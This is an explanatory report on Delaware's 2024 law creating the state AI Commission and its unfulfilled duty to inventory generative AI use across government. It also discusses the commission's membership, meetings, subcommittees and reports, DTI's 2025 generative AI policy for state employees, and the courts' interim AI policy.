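# Delaware's AI Commission and its inventory of state government AI use

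## The 2024 law and the inventory it requires

The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission has 23 voting members and advises the state on artificial intelligence. Delaware's legislature, the General Assembly, created it in July 2024 through House Bill 333 and placed it inside the Department of Technology and Information (DTI), the state's central technology agency. The head of DTI, the Chief Information Officer (CIO), sits on the commission and supplies its staff. The commission must, among other duties, compile an inventory of all the generative AI in use across state government. It will expire on 17 July 2034 unless the General Assembly extends it.

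Governments inventory their AI use because AI tends to enter agencies piecemeal. One office buys a chatbot, a supplier adds a drafting tool to software that another office already has, and an employee pastes a letter into a free AI website. Without a list, nobody can say which tools handle residents' personal data, affect decisions about residents, or are good enough for other agencies to copy. State Representative Krista Griffith, the Democrat who sponsored the bill, said in Delaware Public Media's *Legislation filed to create Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission* that she most wanted to understand "where are we using AI" and how it affects people, so that the state could deal with harmful uses and encourage helpful ones.

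The law defines both AI and generative AI. Its text, now in Title 29 of the Delaware Code as the subchapter *Delaware Artificial Intelligence (AI) Commission*, defines AI as a "machine-based system" that works towards objectives people have given it and can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This covers both a program that picks tax returns for audit and a chatbot. Generative AI is the narrower class of models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" in order to produce "derived synthetic content", such as text, images, audio or video. These models, the best known of which is ChatGPT, learn patterns from a large body of writing or pictures and produce new work that resembles it.

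### From data privacy to House Bill 333

Griffith came to AI through her work on the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act, which became law in September 2023. The work led her to think that consumers did not understand how or where companies collected their data. AI systems rely heavily on personal data, and Griffith told Spotlight Delaware (2024) that "the next step in that process" was to get a handle on AI. In WMDT's *Delaware lawmakers consider creating AI Commission*, she said the new body should improve state services and protect privacy.

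The sponsors introduced the bill on 18 January 2024. The Delaware House Democrats' announcement, *Griffith Bill Would Guide the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Delaware* (2024), described a "comprehensive inventory" as one of the commission's primary responsibilities. LegiScan's *DE HB333* (2024) lists fifteen Democrats and one Republican as sponsors. The House passed the bill 34–0 on 7 May, and the Senate passed it 18–0 on 20 June. Because the Senate had amended it, the House voted again on 25 June and passed it 38–0. Governor John Carney signed it on 17 July (Griffith, *Annual Report on the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission*, 2024).

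Legislators amended only the bill's membership provisions before passing it. According to DataGuidance's *Delaware* (2024), a House amendment added four state officials to the commission and reworded the description of the private-sector seats, and a Senate amendment added two legislators. The inventory clause has the same wording in the bill as introduced (Delaware General Assembly, *House Bill No. 333*, 2024), in an unofficial copy of the amended text (AGORA, *Delaware H 333 (Artificial Intelligence Commission)*, 2024), and in the current code.

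### The five duties and the inventory clause

Section 9041C of Title 29 gives the commission five duties:

- to recommend legislative and executive action on AI to the General Assembly and the CIO
- to develop and recommend statewide processes, principles and guidelines for agencies that use AI
- to encourage agencies to use AI where it would improve services
- to examine, develop and recommend measures that keep citizens safe and protect individual rights where AI is in use in Delaware
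- to conduct the inventory of generative AI and identify high-risk areas for its use.

Most of the Commission's five duties are to advise or encourage. The inventory is the only one that requires compiling facts, and the only one limited to generative AI rather than covering all AI.

The commission must list "all generative AI usage" in the state's executive, legislative and judicial agencies. "All" sets no minimum size, so a trial with two users belongs on the list along with a department-wide contract. "Usage" is also broad. It should cover an employee who drafts letters with a free chatbot, which a list of systems or purchases would miss because the agency never bought anything. It is unclear whether a consultant's use of a chatbot to write a report for an agency counts as usage "in" the agency. It is also unclear whether each entry should be a tool or a task that staff do with it. A list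 of tasks would be much longer.

The clause covers three branches of government, including the courts and the General Assembly's own offices as well as the departments under the governor. The subchapter does not define "agency", but the chapter does. The chapter's definition, in the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 185*, begins with "every board, department, bureau, commission" and similar authorities. The version in FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 29. State Government § 9003C. Definitions* ends with universities and local education agencies, apparently as exceptions. If they are exceptions, and if that definition governs the inventory, the commission need not list how lecturers and schoolteachers use AI.

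The commission must also identify "high risk areas for the implementation of generative AI". An area is presumably a field of work, such as child protection or criminal sentencing, in which a false statement from a model could do serious harm. The commission could name such fields before finishing the inventory, or without one. The sponsors promised in their announcement that the commission would identify high-risk areas "in each" of the three branches' agencies. The law does not include the words "in each", so a single statewide list of areas would satisfy it.

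Restricting the inventory to generative AI has large practical effects. Petrowich (2024) reported in *Delaware AI Commission hosts first meeting* that the Department of Transportation has spent several years on software that predicts traffic flow from five minutes to an hour ahead and helps staff adjust signal timings. This software is plainly AI under the statute, because it makes predictions and recommendations that influence a real environment. It is probably not generative AI, because few people would call a forecast of cars per minute "synthetic content". It could arguably qualify, since the definition extends to "other digital content" and some forecasting models work by generating simulated data. On the ordinary reading, however, the commission could complete its inventory without including the traffic software.

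The required inventory would also miss some of the uses that worried Griffith most. When she introduced the bill, she spoke of predictive policing and of algorithms that create barriers to loans, insurance or jobs. Such tools usually score or rank people rather than generate content, so the law would not require the inventory to include a state agency's use of one unless it also had a generative component. The commission may go beyond this requirement. Petrowich reported that at its first meeting it planned to catalogue agencies' current AI efforts, including the traffic software.

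### What the law leaves open

House Bill 333 sets no deadline for the inventory, so the only outer limit is the commission's expiry in 2034. The bill does set dates for other duties, requiring the commission to hold its first meeting by 1 August 2024 and to submit a report by 31 December each year. It also has rules on members who miss three meetings in a row and on mileage and tolls.

The law also does not require the commission to publish the inventory or update it, although a list of generative AI tools goes out of date quickly. The commission's annual report must cover its activities in the past year and its goals for the next, and may propose new laws or policies, but it does not have to contain the inventory. If the commission had done the inventory, it would presumably say so under "activities", but a single sentence would be enough to comply.

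The law also doesn't say which facts to record for each use. An inventory could list only product names, but it would be more useful if each entry also gave the agency, the purpose, the data that staff put in, the supplier and the person responsible. The law doesn't define "high risk" either, so the commission must choose its own test. It could reasonably base that test on the sensitivity of the data or on the consequences for the person affected.

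The commission can fix most of these omissions itself. It may adopt rules for its own operation, and nothing prevents it from setting a date, designing a form or voting to publish the inventory. It may also take on duties that the governor, the CIO or the General Assembly refers to it, so any of them could ask for a published list without a new statute.

The commission must inventory what agencies do, but the subchapter does not expressly require agencies to reply, and it contains no power to demand records and no penalty for silence. The duty to list "all" usage arguably implies a duty on others to cooperate, though that would be awkward to argue against a court or a legislative office. The Delaware General Assembly has provided for DTI to "create, implement, and enforce" technology policies for agencies. The commission has no such power, so it must rely on goodwill or on DTI's authority,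 which is limited where the courts and the legislature are concerned.

### Who sits on the commission

With so little power to compel, the commission depends heavily on its members. The law divides the 23 voting seats as follows.

| Members | Seats | How they reach the commission |
|---|---|---|
| State officials, or people they designate | 12 | By virtue of office |
| Legislators | 4 | The leaders of the Senate and the House each appoint one from the majority and one from the minority |
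| AI specialists from higher education | 3 | The governor and the two legislative leaders appoint one each |
| People from companies that develop or use AI | 3 | The governor and the two legislative leaders appoint one each |
| Lawyer with expertise in constitutional rights | 1 | The governor appoints |

The twelve officials are the CIO, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the Secretary of State, the State Election Commissioner, the Director of the Office of Management and Budget, the secretaries of Labor, Education, Transportation, Health and Social Services, and Safety and Homeland Security, and the Executive Director of the Government Efficiency and Accountability Review Board (GEAR), a state body that tracks efficiency projects. When one of these officials leaves office, the successor takes the seat. Gregory Lane was CIO when the commission first met, but StateScoop has since reported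 that Lane stepped down and Jordan Schulties became interim CIO.

Counting the four legislators, 16 of the 23 members come from the government whose AI the commission is to list. The sponsors had proposed 10 government members out of 17. The amendments added six government seats and no outside ones. The amended bill listed 23 seats but gave the total as 19, the original 17 plus the Senate's two. The code now has the correct figure.

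This arrangement gives the state access to officials who know where their departments already use AI, or can find out. A secretary who sits on the commission can also have staff compile the department's entry, which is important because the commission cannot compel one. The Chief Justice's seat may be the most valuable for this purpose, since it gives the commission access to the courts that no executive agency could easily provide.

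Having state officials as members makes the commission less independent. An official who helps decide what counts as high risk may be judging a tool that their own department has just bought, and a full inventory could embarrass several members. A quorum is a majority of the membership, or twelve if only voting members count, so the twelve officials could meet and adopt findings with no legislator or outside expert present. Nothing suggests that they have done so, but the seven outsiders can be outvoted even when they attend. The commission did elect its first officers from outside the group of officials, with Griffith as chair, Sunita Chandrasekaran of the University of Delaware as vice chair and Richard Jester of JPMorgan Chase as secretary.

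The access is also uneven. The Department of Correction and the State Housing Authority have no seats, though both appear among the cabinet posts in *Second Round Of Governor Meyer's Cabinet Nominees Confirmed By State Senate* (Delaware Office of the Governor, 2025). Finance, Human Resources and Agriculture, which were part of an earlier round of confirmations (Delaware Office of the Governor, 2025), have no seats either. The same is true of two departments from the final round (Delaware Office of the Governor, 2025), Natural Resources and Environmental Control, and Services for Children, Youth and Their Families. The inventory duty covers all of these agencies. But a mistaken summary of someone's file could do real damage in prisons and children's services, and the commission has to request information from those departments without having a member from either.

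Fisher (2024), in *House Bill No. 333 Artificial Intelligence Commission*, wrote to legislators on behalf of the Governor's Advisory Council for Exceptional Citizens. The council supported the bill but asked that the commission include a member from the disability community who understood both AI and electronic accessibility. It noted that AI can help people with disabilities communicate and learn if its designers have them in mind. The final list of members does not include such a seat.

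The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 16* (2025) amended the law for one stated purpose, to add to the commission a nonvoting high school student whom the chair appoints each year. Open States' *HB 16* (2025) records votes of 36–0 in the House and 19–0 in the Senate, and the governor signed the bill on 13 May. The Delaware AI Commission's *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025), which misnumbers the bill as 33, reports that a student from Brandywine High School took the seat. The enacted text also tidied the definitions and added the word "voting" in a few places, but it left the inventory duty unchanged. The bill's four lead sponsors were Griffith, Representative Jeffrey Spiegelman and Senators Stephanie Hansen and Brian Pettyjohn, the same four legislators who sat on the commission.

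## The commission's first two years and its annual reports

The commission first met on 24 July 2024, a week after Governor Carney signed House Bill 333. By 22 December 2025, the date of its second annual report, it had held six full meetings, set up three subcommittees and reported twice to the governor and the General Assembly. Neither report mentions the inventory.

### The first meeting

More than 40 people came to the meeting at DTI's offices in Dover, according to Spotlight Delaware. Nineteen of the 23 seats had members by then. Carney filled the governor's three seats that autumn, including the one for a constitutional lawyer. Griffith named nobody for the last private-sector seat in the 2024 report.

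The members elected officers, voted on how often to meet and reviewed the tasks the law had given them, so they knew about the inventory duty from the start. They also heard an overview of AI and "current use cases", which Griffith did not list in the report. Petrowich and Spotlight Delaware each described only one use, the Department of Transportation's traffic software.

Spotlight Delaware's list of agenda items for the year includes guest speakers, training, guardrails and safe spaces for testing AI, but not the catalogue of agencies' AI efforts that Petrowich reported. The only source for the planned catalogue is one sentence in a news story, and the commission did not mention it in either annual report.

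Members also discussed how often to meet. Richard Jester, the secretary, wanted to meet every other month because a new version of ChatGPT or of Meta's Llama models could come out between meetings and change a tool's accuracy and cost. A plan made in one quarter, he said, "might actually be irrelevant by the next quarter". Griffith thought quarterly meetings would work better, with special meetings when needed and subcommittees to share the work. The commission settled on quarterly meetings.

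Jester's argument also applies to an inventory, but more to some parts than others. A new model version would soon make an entry's price and accuracy figures wrong. The agency, task and kind of data would usually stay the same for longer, so a list of tasks should stay accurate longer than a list of products and versions. New uses are harder to track because a supplier can add a drafting feature to existing software at any time. If the commission revised the list only at its quarterly meetings, the list could be missing up to three months of new uses, and meeting every other month would reduce that only slightly. Having DTI's staff keep a running list for the commission to review would be more practical.

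### The traffic software

The traffic software is the best documented AI system presented to the commission, and it gives some idea of what an inventory entry would involve. A federal grant supported the work from 2019 to 2023. The department's *Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Integrated Transportation Management System (AI-ITMS) Final Report 2023* (2024) describes a platform that collects data from road detectors, cameras, connected vehicles and apps such as Waze. A deep-learning model learns patterns from this data and forecasts traffic. The department reported that the forecasts were within 10% of the true figure for traffic volume and within 3% for speed. On part of US Route 13, the software could also control a group of signals directly.

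The platform also detects crashes, with mixed results. A Federal Highway Administration summary, *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Integrated Transportation Management System*, gives a detection rate of 87% on Interstate 95 and 56% on Delaware Route 1. The software took an average of 14 minutes and 33 seconds to detect an incident on a freeway, against a target of 10 minutes. Most of the delay came from the department's older systems. When the grant ended, the department was still refining the algorithms and had not fully deployed them.

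The public can read these figures because federal law requires grant recipients to report each year on costs, benefits and whether a project has met expectations. House Bill 333 does not require similar reports from agencies that use AI, and the commission's reports contain no comparable information about any system.

The example also shows that it can be hard to decide what counts as one entry. The department divides the platform into eight services, including traffic prediction, crash detection and camera monitoring. It rated each service separately, in up to three parts of the state, on a federal nine-point scale of technical readiness. The ratings ranged from 5 (demonstrated in a laboratory) to 8 (proven in operation). A single entry marked "in use" would hide those differences, while eight entries would make the department look like a much heavier user of AI than a department that had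 bought one large product. The commission would face the same choice with generative AI, since one office software package can contain several drafting and summarising tools.

### The 2024 report

Griffith sent the first annual report on 31 December 2024, the legal deadline. It is a three-page letter, and much of it covers appointments and that year's two meetings. At the second meeting, on 24 October, members heard another overview of AI and an update on the state's data privacy law from the Delaware Department of Justice. They discussed training for state employees and the public, and whether Delaware could develop an open-source AI model. They approved two subcommittees, one on training and one on the state's ability to build its own model.

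The letter does not identify any AI system that an agency was using. It includes no count of systems, method for collecting the information or list of high-risk areas. It makes no recommendations, although Petrowich had reported that the first set was due by the end of the year. Griffith wrote that in 2025 the commission would "continue to focus on the mandates provided for in the Act", which include the inventory, and would consider adding subcommittees on specific areas.

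The commission was five months old, had met twice and was still receiving members, so it would be unreasonable to expect a full inventory at that point. But it could have agreed on a form or sent agencies a first request for information, and it could have reported either step in a sentence.

### The 2025 report

The second report is about as long and covers the subcommittees in more detail than the full commission. It lists the dates of four meetings in 2025 but does not describe what happened at each. The table combines information about the six meetings from the two reports and news coverage.

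| Meeting | Recorded business |
|---|---|
| 24 July 2024 | Officers, meeting schedule, current uses of AI, duties under the law |
| 24 October 2024 | Training, a state-built model, data privacy; two subcommittees approved |
| 24 January 2025 | Date only |
| 25 July 2025 | The state's generative AI policy; work on a test programme for agentic AI approved |
| 24 October 2025 | Date only |
| 19 December 2025 | Date only |

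The Delaware AI Commission did not meet for six months between January and July 2025, despite its quarterly schedule, and the report gives no reason. The commission scheduled each of its four 2026 meetings for an hour and a half. If the earlier ones were about as long, the full commission met for roughly nine hours in total in its first two years. That is enough time to design and supervise an inventory, but staff or a subcommittee would have to carry it out.

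The report again has no inventory, count, method or list of high-risk areas. A background paragraph at the end describes how House Bill 333 passed but leaves out the duties it created. The report also does not repeat Griffith's 2024 assurance about the law's mandates. For 2026, the commission listed its meeting dates and said it expected to work on draft legislation for the test programme.

Members heard informal evidence about generative AI use in July 2025, when DTI presented its new policy. Government Technology's *Delaware Releases New State Policy for the Use of GenAI* quotes Anthony Collins, a DTI director, as telling them that employees "might be using it in their work lives" but were unsure what was acceptable. DTI had been taking calls from staff asking about this. Owen Lefkon, a commission member from the Attorney General's office, said that in almost every employee review, staff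 asked to use AI in their jobs. These remarks suggest strong demand and some unrecorded use. In Government Technology's account, neither man said how many employees or agencies were using the tools, a year after the law had called for a list of all such use.

### Three subcommittees, none for the inventory

Griffith had proposed subcommittees at the first meeting to spread the workload. The commission created three, and the Delaware AI Commission's *Subcommittees* listed the same three in August 2026. None of them is assigned the inventory.

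The training subcommittee, which CIO Gregory Lane chaired in 2025, works on teaching state employees and the public to use AI responsibly. The state launched courses for its employees in March 2026, according to Delaware News' *Delaware Launches New Statewide AI Training for State Employees* (2026). This subcommittee would have been well suited to survey agencies, because trainers need to know which tools people use and for what. Its members include officials from Labor, Education, Human Resources and the Office of Management and Budget, who could have taken a questionnaire back to their departments. Human Resources has no seat on the full commission, so the subcommittee slightly extends the commission's reach.

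Sunita Chandrasekaran, the vice chair, leads the subcommittee on AI models. It is studying whether Delaware should create its own model, which would give the state more control over residents' data and make it less dependent on outside suppliers. The commission also hopes to avoid "opaque high cost subscriptions". An inventory would make it easier to judge whether the state needs its own model, because it could show what agencies already subscribe to and how they use it. A custom model may not be worth building if most agencies only need help drafting letters, but the case is stronger if several handle confidential records that they cannot send to a supplier. To settle this, an inventory would need to include costs and types of data, and the law doesn't require either.

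The third subcommittee deals with a test programme for agentic AI, systems that can make decisions and act with some autonomy. The General Assembly requested the programme in House Joint Resolution 7, which passed the House 40–0 and the Senate 21–0 in June 2025, according to Open States' *HJR 7* (2025). The resolution directs the commission to work with the Secretary of State on a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can try out new technology under supervision while the state temporarily relaxes some of its rules. The first field is corporate governance, because so many large companies are incorporated in Delaware. The commission approved the work on 25 July, two days after the governor signed the resolution. In Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez asked whether the state should let an AI agent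 form a limited liability company, and said officials had "way more questions than any kind of answer". Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) gave January 2026 as the date for draft legislation, but Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported in April that the subcommittee was still only about to review a draft. A 36-page version, Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June.

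Even with that delay, the test programme went from a resolution to a long draft bill in less than a year. It had a target date, a senior official as a partner and unanimous votes from legislators only weeks earlier. The inventory had no target date, and no official outside the commission shared responsibility for it. By August 2026 the sandbox subcommittee was also the largest of the three, with 15 members, compared with 12 for training and 11 for AI models. It deals mainly with private companies' use of AI, whereas the inventory covers the state's own use. The General Assembly's instruction on the inventory was a year older than its instruction on the test programme, but both were direct, so the commission can hardly be blamed for working on the test programme.

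### Minutes and other public records

The reports don't describe what members discussed at three of the six meetings, and minutes could show whether the inventory came up. The Delaware AI Commission's home page, *About Delaware’s AI Commission*, restates the inventory duty and lists subcommittee meetings from October 2025. Its *Public Meetings* page has a notice that no upcoming meetings are scheduled, but it has no agendas or minutes. The home page links to the state's public meeting calendar, which may have them.

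Searches found no published inventory from these two years, and no minutes, agency survey or presentation about one. DTI or the commission may have started work on an inventory without publishing anything.

GEAR's board papers are another place where such work might appear, because GEAR's executive director sits on the commission. In their October and December 2025 updates to the board, GEAR's staff listed only the dates of commission and subcommittee meetings. The October slides from GEAR (2025) also mention a Department of Transportation project to improve customer support with AI, which had won a state award in 2024. The project's title does not make clear whether it uses generative AI. The commission did not include it in either annual report, although a basic list could have started with projects like this one that the state had already publicised.

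The same slides describe a statewide inventory that Delaware did complete, which covers the land the state owns or leases. Agencies had kept separate lists, which went out of date whenever an agency bought or sold property. The Office of Management and Budget began exploratory work in September 2019, won approval for a business case in 2022 and awarded a contract in January 2024. The system went into use in mid-2025 and combined data from 13 agencies. Staff reported that agencies' records varied in depth and that it was hard to get agencies to cooperate.

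Delaware took almost six years to inventory its land, so the lack of an AI inventory after 17 months is not unusual by the state's own standards. An AI inventory would be easier to start because it could begin as a questionnaire and would not need mapping software. But agencies already had lists of their land, and they may have no record of which employees use a chatbot. The land project also had a contractor and a DTI project manager, and the commission has not reported having either for the AI inventory.

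GEAR already collects information regularly from much of the government. GEAR (2025) told its board that by December 2025 its tracking system covered 163 projects from 15 agencies, the courts and a cross-agency team. Project leads enter each project's phase, progress and estimated savings. A similar form for generative AI could reach many of the bodies the law covers, although the General Assembly's own offices do not appear among the organisations that report to GEAR.

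## The July 2025 policy on generative AI

DTI wrote the rules that state employees must follow when they use generative AI. Its Enterprise Policy on Generative Artificial Intelligence, numbered OT-AI-001, took effect on 3 July 2025. Anthony Collins of DTI presented the policy to the Delaware AI Commission on 25 July, and the commission reported that it had reviewed it. The commission did not have to adopt the policy, because DTI acted under its own power to create and enforce technology policies. According to FindLaw's copy of the Delaware Code, DTI may also set standards for how agencies acquire and use technology, and audit agencies for compliance.

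The policy gave the executive branch much of the AI guidance that the commission was responsible for developing. It carries more weight than a recommendation because DTI can enforce it.

No later version of the policy was found. The state was still teaching it to employees in March 2026, and the releases listed on Delaware News' *Department of Technology and Information* page up to mid-November 2026 do not announce a new one. DTI's leadership has changed since it issued the policy, so any revision would come under different leaders. Bob Osmond became CIO in May 2026, and DTI named Tina Donbeck chief technology officer in August and Greg Godbout to the same title in October.

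Collins told the commission that the policy provided "just enough governance to guide people" and left them free to learn and experiment, according to Government Technology. He called it the first of many steps. Commission member Owen Lefkon praised DTI for balancing a statewide policy with agencies' need for flexibility. No published criticism of the policy was found, but it has weaknesses, mainly in how it handles mistakes that could harm residents.

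### Risks the policy lists

DTI lists five risks in the policy, two of which come from what employees put into a tool. The first is disclosure. An employee who pastes a letter into a public chatbot gives its contents to the company that runs the chatbot, which may keep them or use them to train its models. The second is re-identification. Even if an employee removes a resident's name and address from a document, an unusual illness, an employer and a date could together identify the person, particularly in a state of only about a million people.

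Two other risks concern the tool's output. It may be biased, for example if it describes one group of applicants less favourably than another. It may also be false, since generative AI can produce made-up facts and legal citations in the same confident tone as real ones. The last risk is legal liability, which could follow from a leak of personal data or a decision based on a false statement.

The policy protects data with bans and approvals that apply before an employee uses a tool, but it relies mostly on the employee to notice bias and false statements afterwards.

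### Rules for all tools

Employees may use generative AI only for state purposes and on state devices. They may not switch to a personal phone or account to avoid the state's safeguards, according to Quinlan in *Delaware's gen AI policy allows ChatGPT, but not DeepSeek*. They must check output independently, by comparing it with a reliable source rather than asking the same chatbot whether it is right. The state may monitor their use.

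The policy also requires employees to label content made exclusively by generative AI. Quinlan described the rule more broadly, as covering any AI-generated content. Under the policy's wording, an employee who rewrites two sentences of a chatbot's letter could reasonably argue that it needs no label. Most official letters probably get at least that much editing, so residents may rarely see a label even if staff use AI often.

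Quinlan reported that the policy "strongly encouraged" agencies to require training before letting employees use generative AI tools. The state launched its training course more than eight months after the policy took effect. According to Delaware News, the course has three self-paced parts that take about an hour and 45 minutes in total and cover the policy, responsible use and the risks of AI.

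The consequences for an employee who breaks the rules are unclear. Delaware law requires merit employees, the state's career civil servants, to sign DTI's acceptable use policy, which is a separate document. If an investigation finds a violation of that policy, the Department of Human Resources must review any discipline that would cost the employee wages, according to FindLaw. A breach of the generative AI policy might also count as a breach of the acceptable use policy, depending on how the state reads the two together.

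The policy also bans tools that originate outside the United States or run on servers abroad. Quinlan named DeepSeek and RedNote, both from Chinese companies, as examples of the "malicious AI models" that employees may not use. The ban would also exclude a chatbot from France or Canada. It makes it less likely that a foreign government will gain control of state data.

The ban is easy to apply to DeepSeek's own website but harder to apply to an American product built on a foreign model. Some developers let anyone download their models, and an American company can run one on its own servers. State data would then stay in the country, but the model would still be foreign. An employee would be unlikely to know where the model came from, so DTI's reviewers would need to ask the supplier which models its product uses.

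### Public and Enterprise GenAI

The policy divides tools into two groups. Public GenAI means tools open to anyone, free or paid, such as the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Enterprise GenAI means tools that an agency obtains under a contract expected to protect state data. Quinlan's examples are Microsoft Copilot and Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers.

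Employees must never give confidential data to Public GenAI, but they may use it without approval if no comparable enterprise tool is available. An enterprise chatbot would probably be comparable to ChatGPT for summarising a document, but perhaps not for making a video. As agencies acquire more enterprise tools, employees will have fewer reasons to use public ones.

An agency that wants an Enterprise GenAI tool needs an approved business case. The tool must work with the state's identity system, so that employees sign in with their state accounts. This should let the state see who has access and remove an employee's access when they leave.

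The Delaware Department of Technology & Information (DTI)'s *IT Business Cases* page describes the approval process. An agency must submit a business case for any AI product that contains state-owned data, whatever it costs, and get approval before signing a contract or starting a trial. A DTI specialist checks that the request is complete and sends it to a governance board, which usually takes five to ten business days. The board considers whether the product is secure and meets state standards, and whether the state already has an approved product that would meet the agency's need. If the agency needs a contract with a supplier, DTI's security team and a second board must approve that too, and the agency must provide a signed agreement on cloud terms and data use.

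An AI tool's access to confidential data also needs approval from the agency's data steward. The Delaware Department of Technology and Information's *State of Delaware Information Security Policy* (2007) defines a data steward as the head of a state organisation or an employee whom the head chooses, with suitable knowledge and authority and a cleared background check. Data stewards already classify their organisation's data by sensitivity and decide whether to approve transfers to outside parties, so approving an AI tool's access fits their existing role. They should be able to judge a record's sensitivity well, but may know much less about how often a model misreads records.

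### An example: a regulation and a case file

Suppose an employee in a benefits office wants to summarise two documents, a published regulation on who qualifies for a benefit and the case file of a resident who has applied for it.

| Document | Public GenAI | Enterprise GenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Published regulation | Allowed without approval if no comparable enterprise tool is available | Allowed if the tool has an approved business case and uses the state's identity system |
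| Benefits case file | Prohibited | Allowed on the same conditions if the data steward also approves |

For the regulation, the employee first checks whether the office has a comparable enterprise tool and, if it does, signs in to that. Otherwise, the employee can open ChatGPT on a state computer, paste in the text and ask for a summary. The employee then compares the summary with the regulation and fixes anything the chatbot left out or made up. If the employee sends out the chatbot's text unchanged, it needs a label. The data steward has no role because the regulation is public.

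The employee may not put the case file into ChatGPT. Deleting the applicant's name would not make this safe, because the remaining details could still identify the person. The office would need an enterprise tool with an approved business case, and the steward would have to approve its use with this kind of data. The employee would then have to check the summary against the file, as with the regulation.

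### Risks to data and risks to residents

The two documents follow different rules because one is confidential. But the summary of the regulation could cause more harm, depending on how the employee uses it. If the office posts it online as advice to applicants and it gives the wrong income limit, eligible people might not apply, and the office might never find out who they were. The policy required no one's approval beforehand because the employee used only public information. An employee who uses AI to sort confidential files by date needs an enterprise tool and a steward's approval, even though a mistake might waste only a few minutes.

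DTI has good reasons to sort uses by data and tool. An employee can usually tell whether a document is confidential, and DTI can check a supplier's security before anyone uses the product. It is harder to predict how a summary will affect someone, particularly if a colleague later uses it for another purpose. Requiring every employee to make that prediction before drafting an email would slow work down, and many people would probably ignore the rule.

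The policy does not rank uses by their effect on residents. The commission would seem to need such a ranking to identify high-risk areas, which the law requires it to do. It would have to ask whether staff use the output to decide on a benefit, a licence or a prison term, whether the person affected would know about a mistake, and how easily the state could correct it. A business case could include these questions. DTI's published list of what its reviewers look for covers security, standards and duplicate products, but not effects on residents.

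### Records for an inventory

DTI's approval process probably gives the state much of the information it needs to start an inventory. This is an inference from the procedures; no source was found showing that DTI or the commission uses the records for that purpose.

Agencies submit business cases through an online system, and approved projects go into DTI's project portfolio. State law also requires a formal plan for each new technology project. According to FindLaw, the plan must include the work to be done, the total cost, the expected savings or added costs, and the source of funding. DTI staff could search the portfolio for projects that use generative AI and record the agency, purpose and cost of each. Data stewards' approvals would show which tools may handle confidential records.

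Another starting point is the state's security policy, which requires data stewards to document their data in a single repository and update it at least every six months. Each entry includes the data's classification, location and business value. DTI could add a field for any generative AI tool that uses the data. In August 2026, DTI put Donbeck in charge of its data management, project delivery and AI teams, which are the most likely to hold the relevant records.

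A list that the Delaware Department of Technology & Information (DTI) compiled from business cases would still miss some enterprise use. DTI exempts renewals from the business case requirement, so a tool that an agency bought years ago might not appear. It also exempts additional licences for software already in use, so an agency could go from 20 users to 2,000 without filing a new request. Another exemption covers purchases under $2,500 if the total cost, including staff time, is below $100,000. This exemption appears to conflict with the rule that AI products containing state data need a business case at any price, and DTI does not explain which takes priority.

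An agency should also file a business case when a supplier adds AI to existing software that contains state data. Routine upgrades are exempt, though, and the agency may not notice the difference between an upgrade that adds AI and a routine one. An approved business case for a general-purpose chatbot shows that staff can use it, but not whether they use it to draft press releases or summarise medical records.

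Public GenAI is much harder to trace because employees don't need approval to use it and so don't file a request. The state would have at most network logs, which might show that a computer connected to ChatGPT on a certain day but would not normally show why. To list these uses, the commission would have to ask the people responsible for them.

DTI can reach those people through its technology coordinators. FindLaw's copy of the law requires DTI to assign one to each state agency. The coordinators are also DTI's main contacts for the courts, the General Assembly, the school districts and several elected officials. The commission could send a short questionnaire through them and combine the answers with DTI's records to get a better list than either source would provide alone.

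### The courts and the legislature

DTI's authority does not extend to all the bodies in the inventory. In PocketLaw's copy of the law that governs DTI, the definition of "agency" excludes the legislative and judicial branches, universities and local education agencies. The inventory clause expressly covers legislative and judicial agencies, so that definition cannot apply to it unchanged and is only weak support for leaving universities and schools out of the inventory.

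The state's security policy states that DTI "has no authority over the customers in Legislative and Judicial Branches". But it requires everyone who uses the state's network and computing systems, including court and legislative staff, to agree to follow all of DTI's policies as a condition of access. A legislative aide who uses a chatbot on the state network should therefore follow the generative AI policy.

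This condition is difficult to enforce. DTI could threaten to withdraw access, but it is unlikely to disconnect a court over a clerk's misuse of a chatbot. The condition also doesn't clearly entitle DTI to a list of the AI tools that a court has bought. The commission would probably depend on the Chief Justice for that list.

The courts had their own rules more than eight months before DTI issued its policy. Chief Justice Collins Seitz signed the order adopting the Delaware Supreme Court's *Interim Policy on the Use of GenAI by Judicial Officers* (2024) on 21 October 2024. The court's Commission on Law and Technology, which is separate from the AI commission, had recommended the policy. It applies to judges, court employees, law clerks, interns, externs and volunteers, who remain responsible for the accuracy of their work and should have training before they use an approved tool.

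The courts are stricter than DTI about which tools people may use. Their Administrative Office must approve a tool before anyone uses it on state equipment, even to summarise a published regulation. Users may not enter non-public information into an unapproved tool on any device. The courts' policy seems to allow a law clerk to use an unapproved chatbot on a personal laptop with public information, whereas DTI's policy limits executive employees to state devices.

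The courts also bar judges and staff from delegating their decisions to generative AI, even if the tool is approved and the data is public. This rule addresses the effect on the person in court more directly than DTI's categories do. It leaves open the difficult question of where help ends and delegation begins, since a judge who relies on an AI summary of the evidence may let the summary shape the decision without asking the AI to decide.

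Both court documents are short because, as the Delaware Supreme Court (2024) explained in a press release, technical details could become outdated within days. Justice Karen Valihura, who co-chairs the court's technology commission, said that generative AI could be helpful but that judges and employees needed "appropriate guardrails". The policy neither requires nor forbids them to use generative AI.

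Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Judges, Law Clerks Cleared to Use Generative AI Tools* (2024) pointed out that the policy does not name the approved tools. The Administrative Office must know which tools it has approved, so the AI commission could ask for that list to start the courts' entry in the inventory. The policy is still labelled interim, and the change log in the Delaware Courts' *Judicial Branch Operating Procedures* shows no revision to it since October 2024.

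It is unclear whether the General Assembly has an AI policy for its members and staff. If it has none, DTI's conditions for using the state network are probably the main limit on an aide who wants a chatbot to summarise a bill or a constituent's letter. The commission's four legislators could find out whether there is a policy and ask the legislative offices which tools their staff use.

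## State use of AI in 2026 and the missing list

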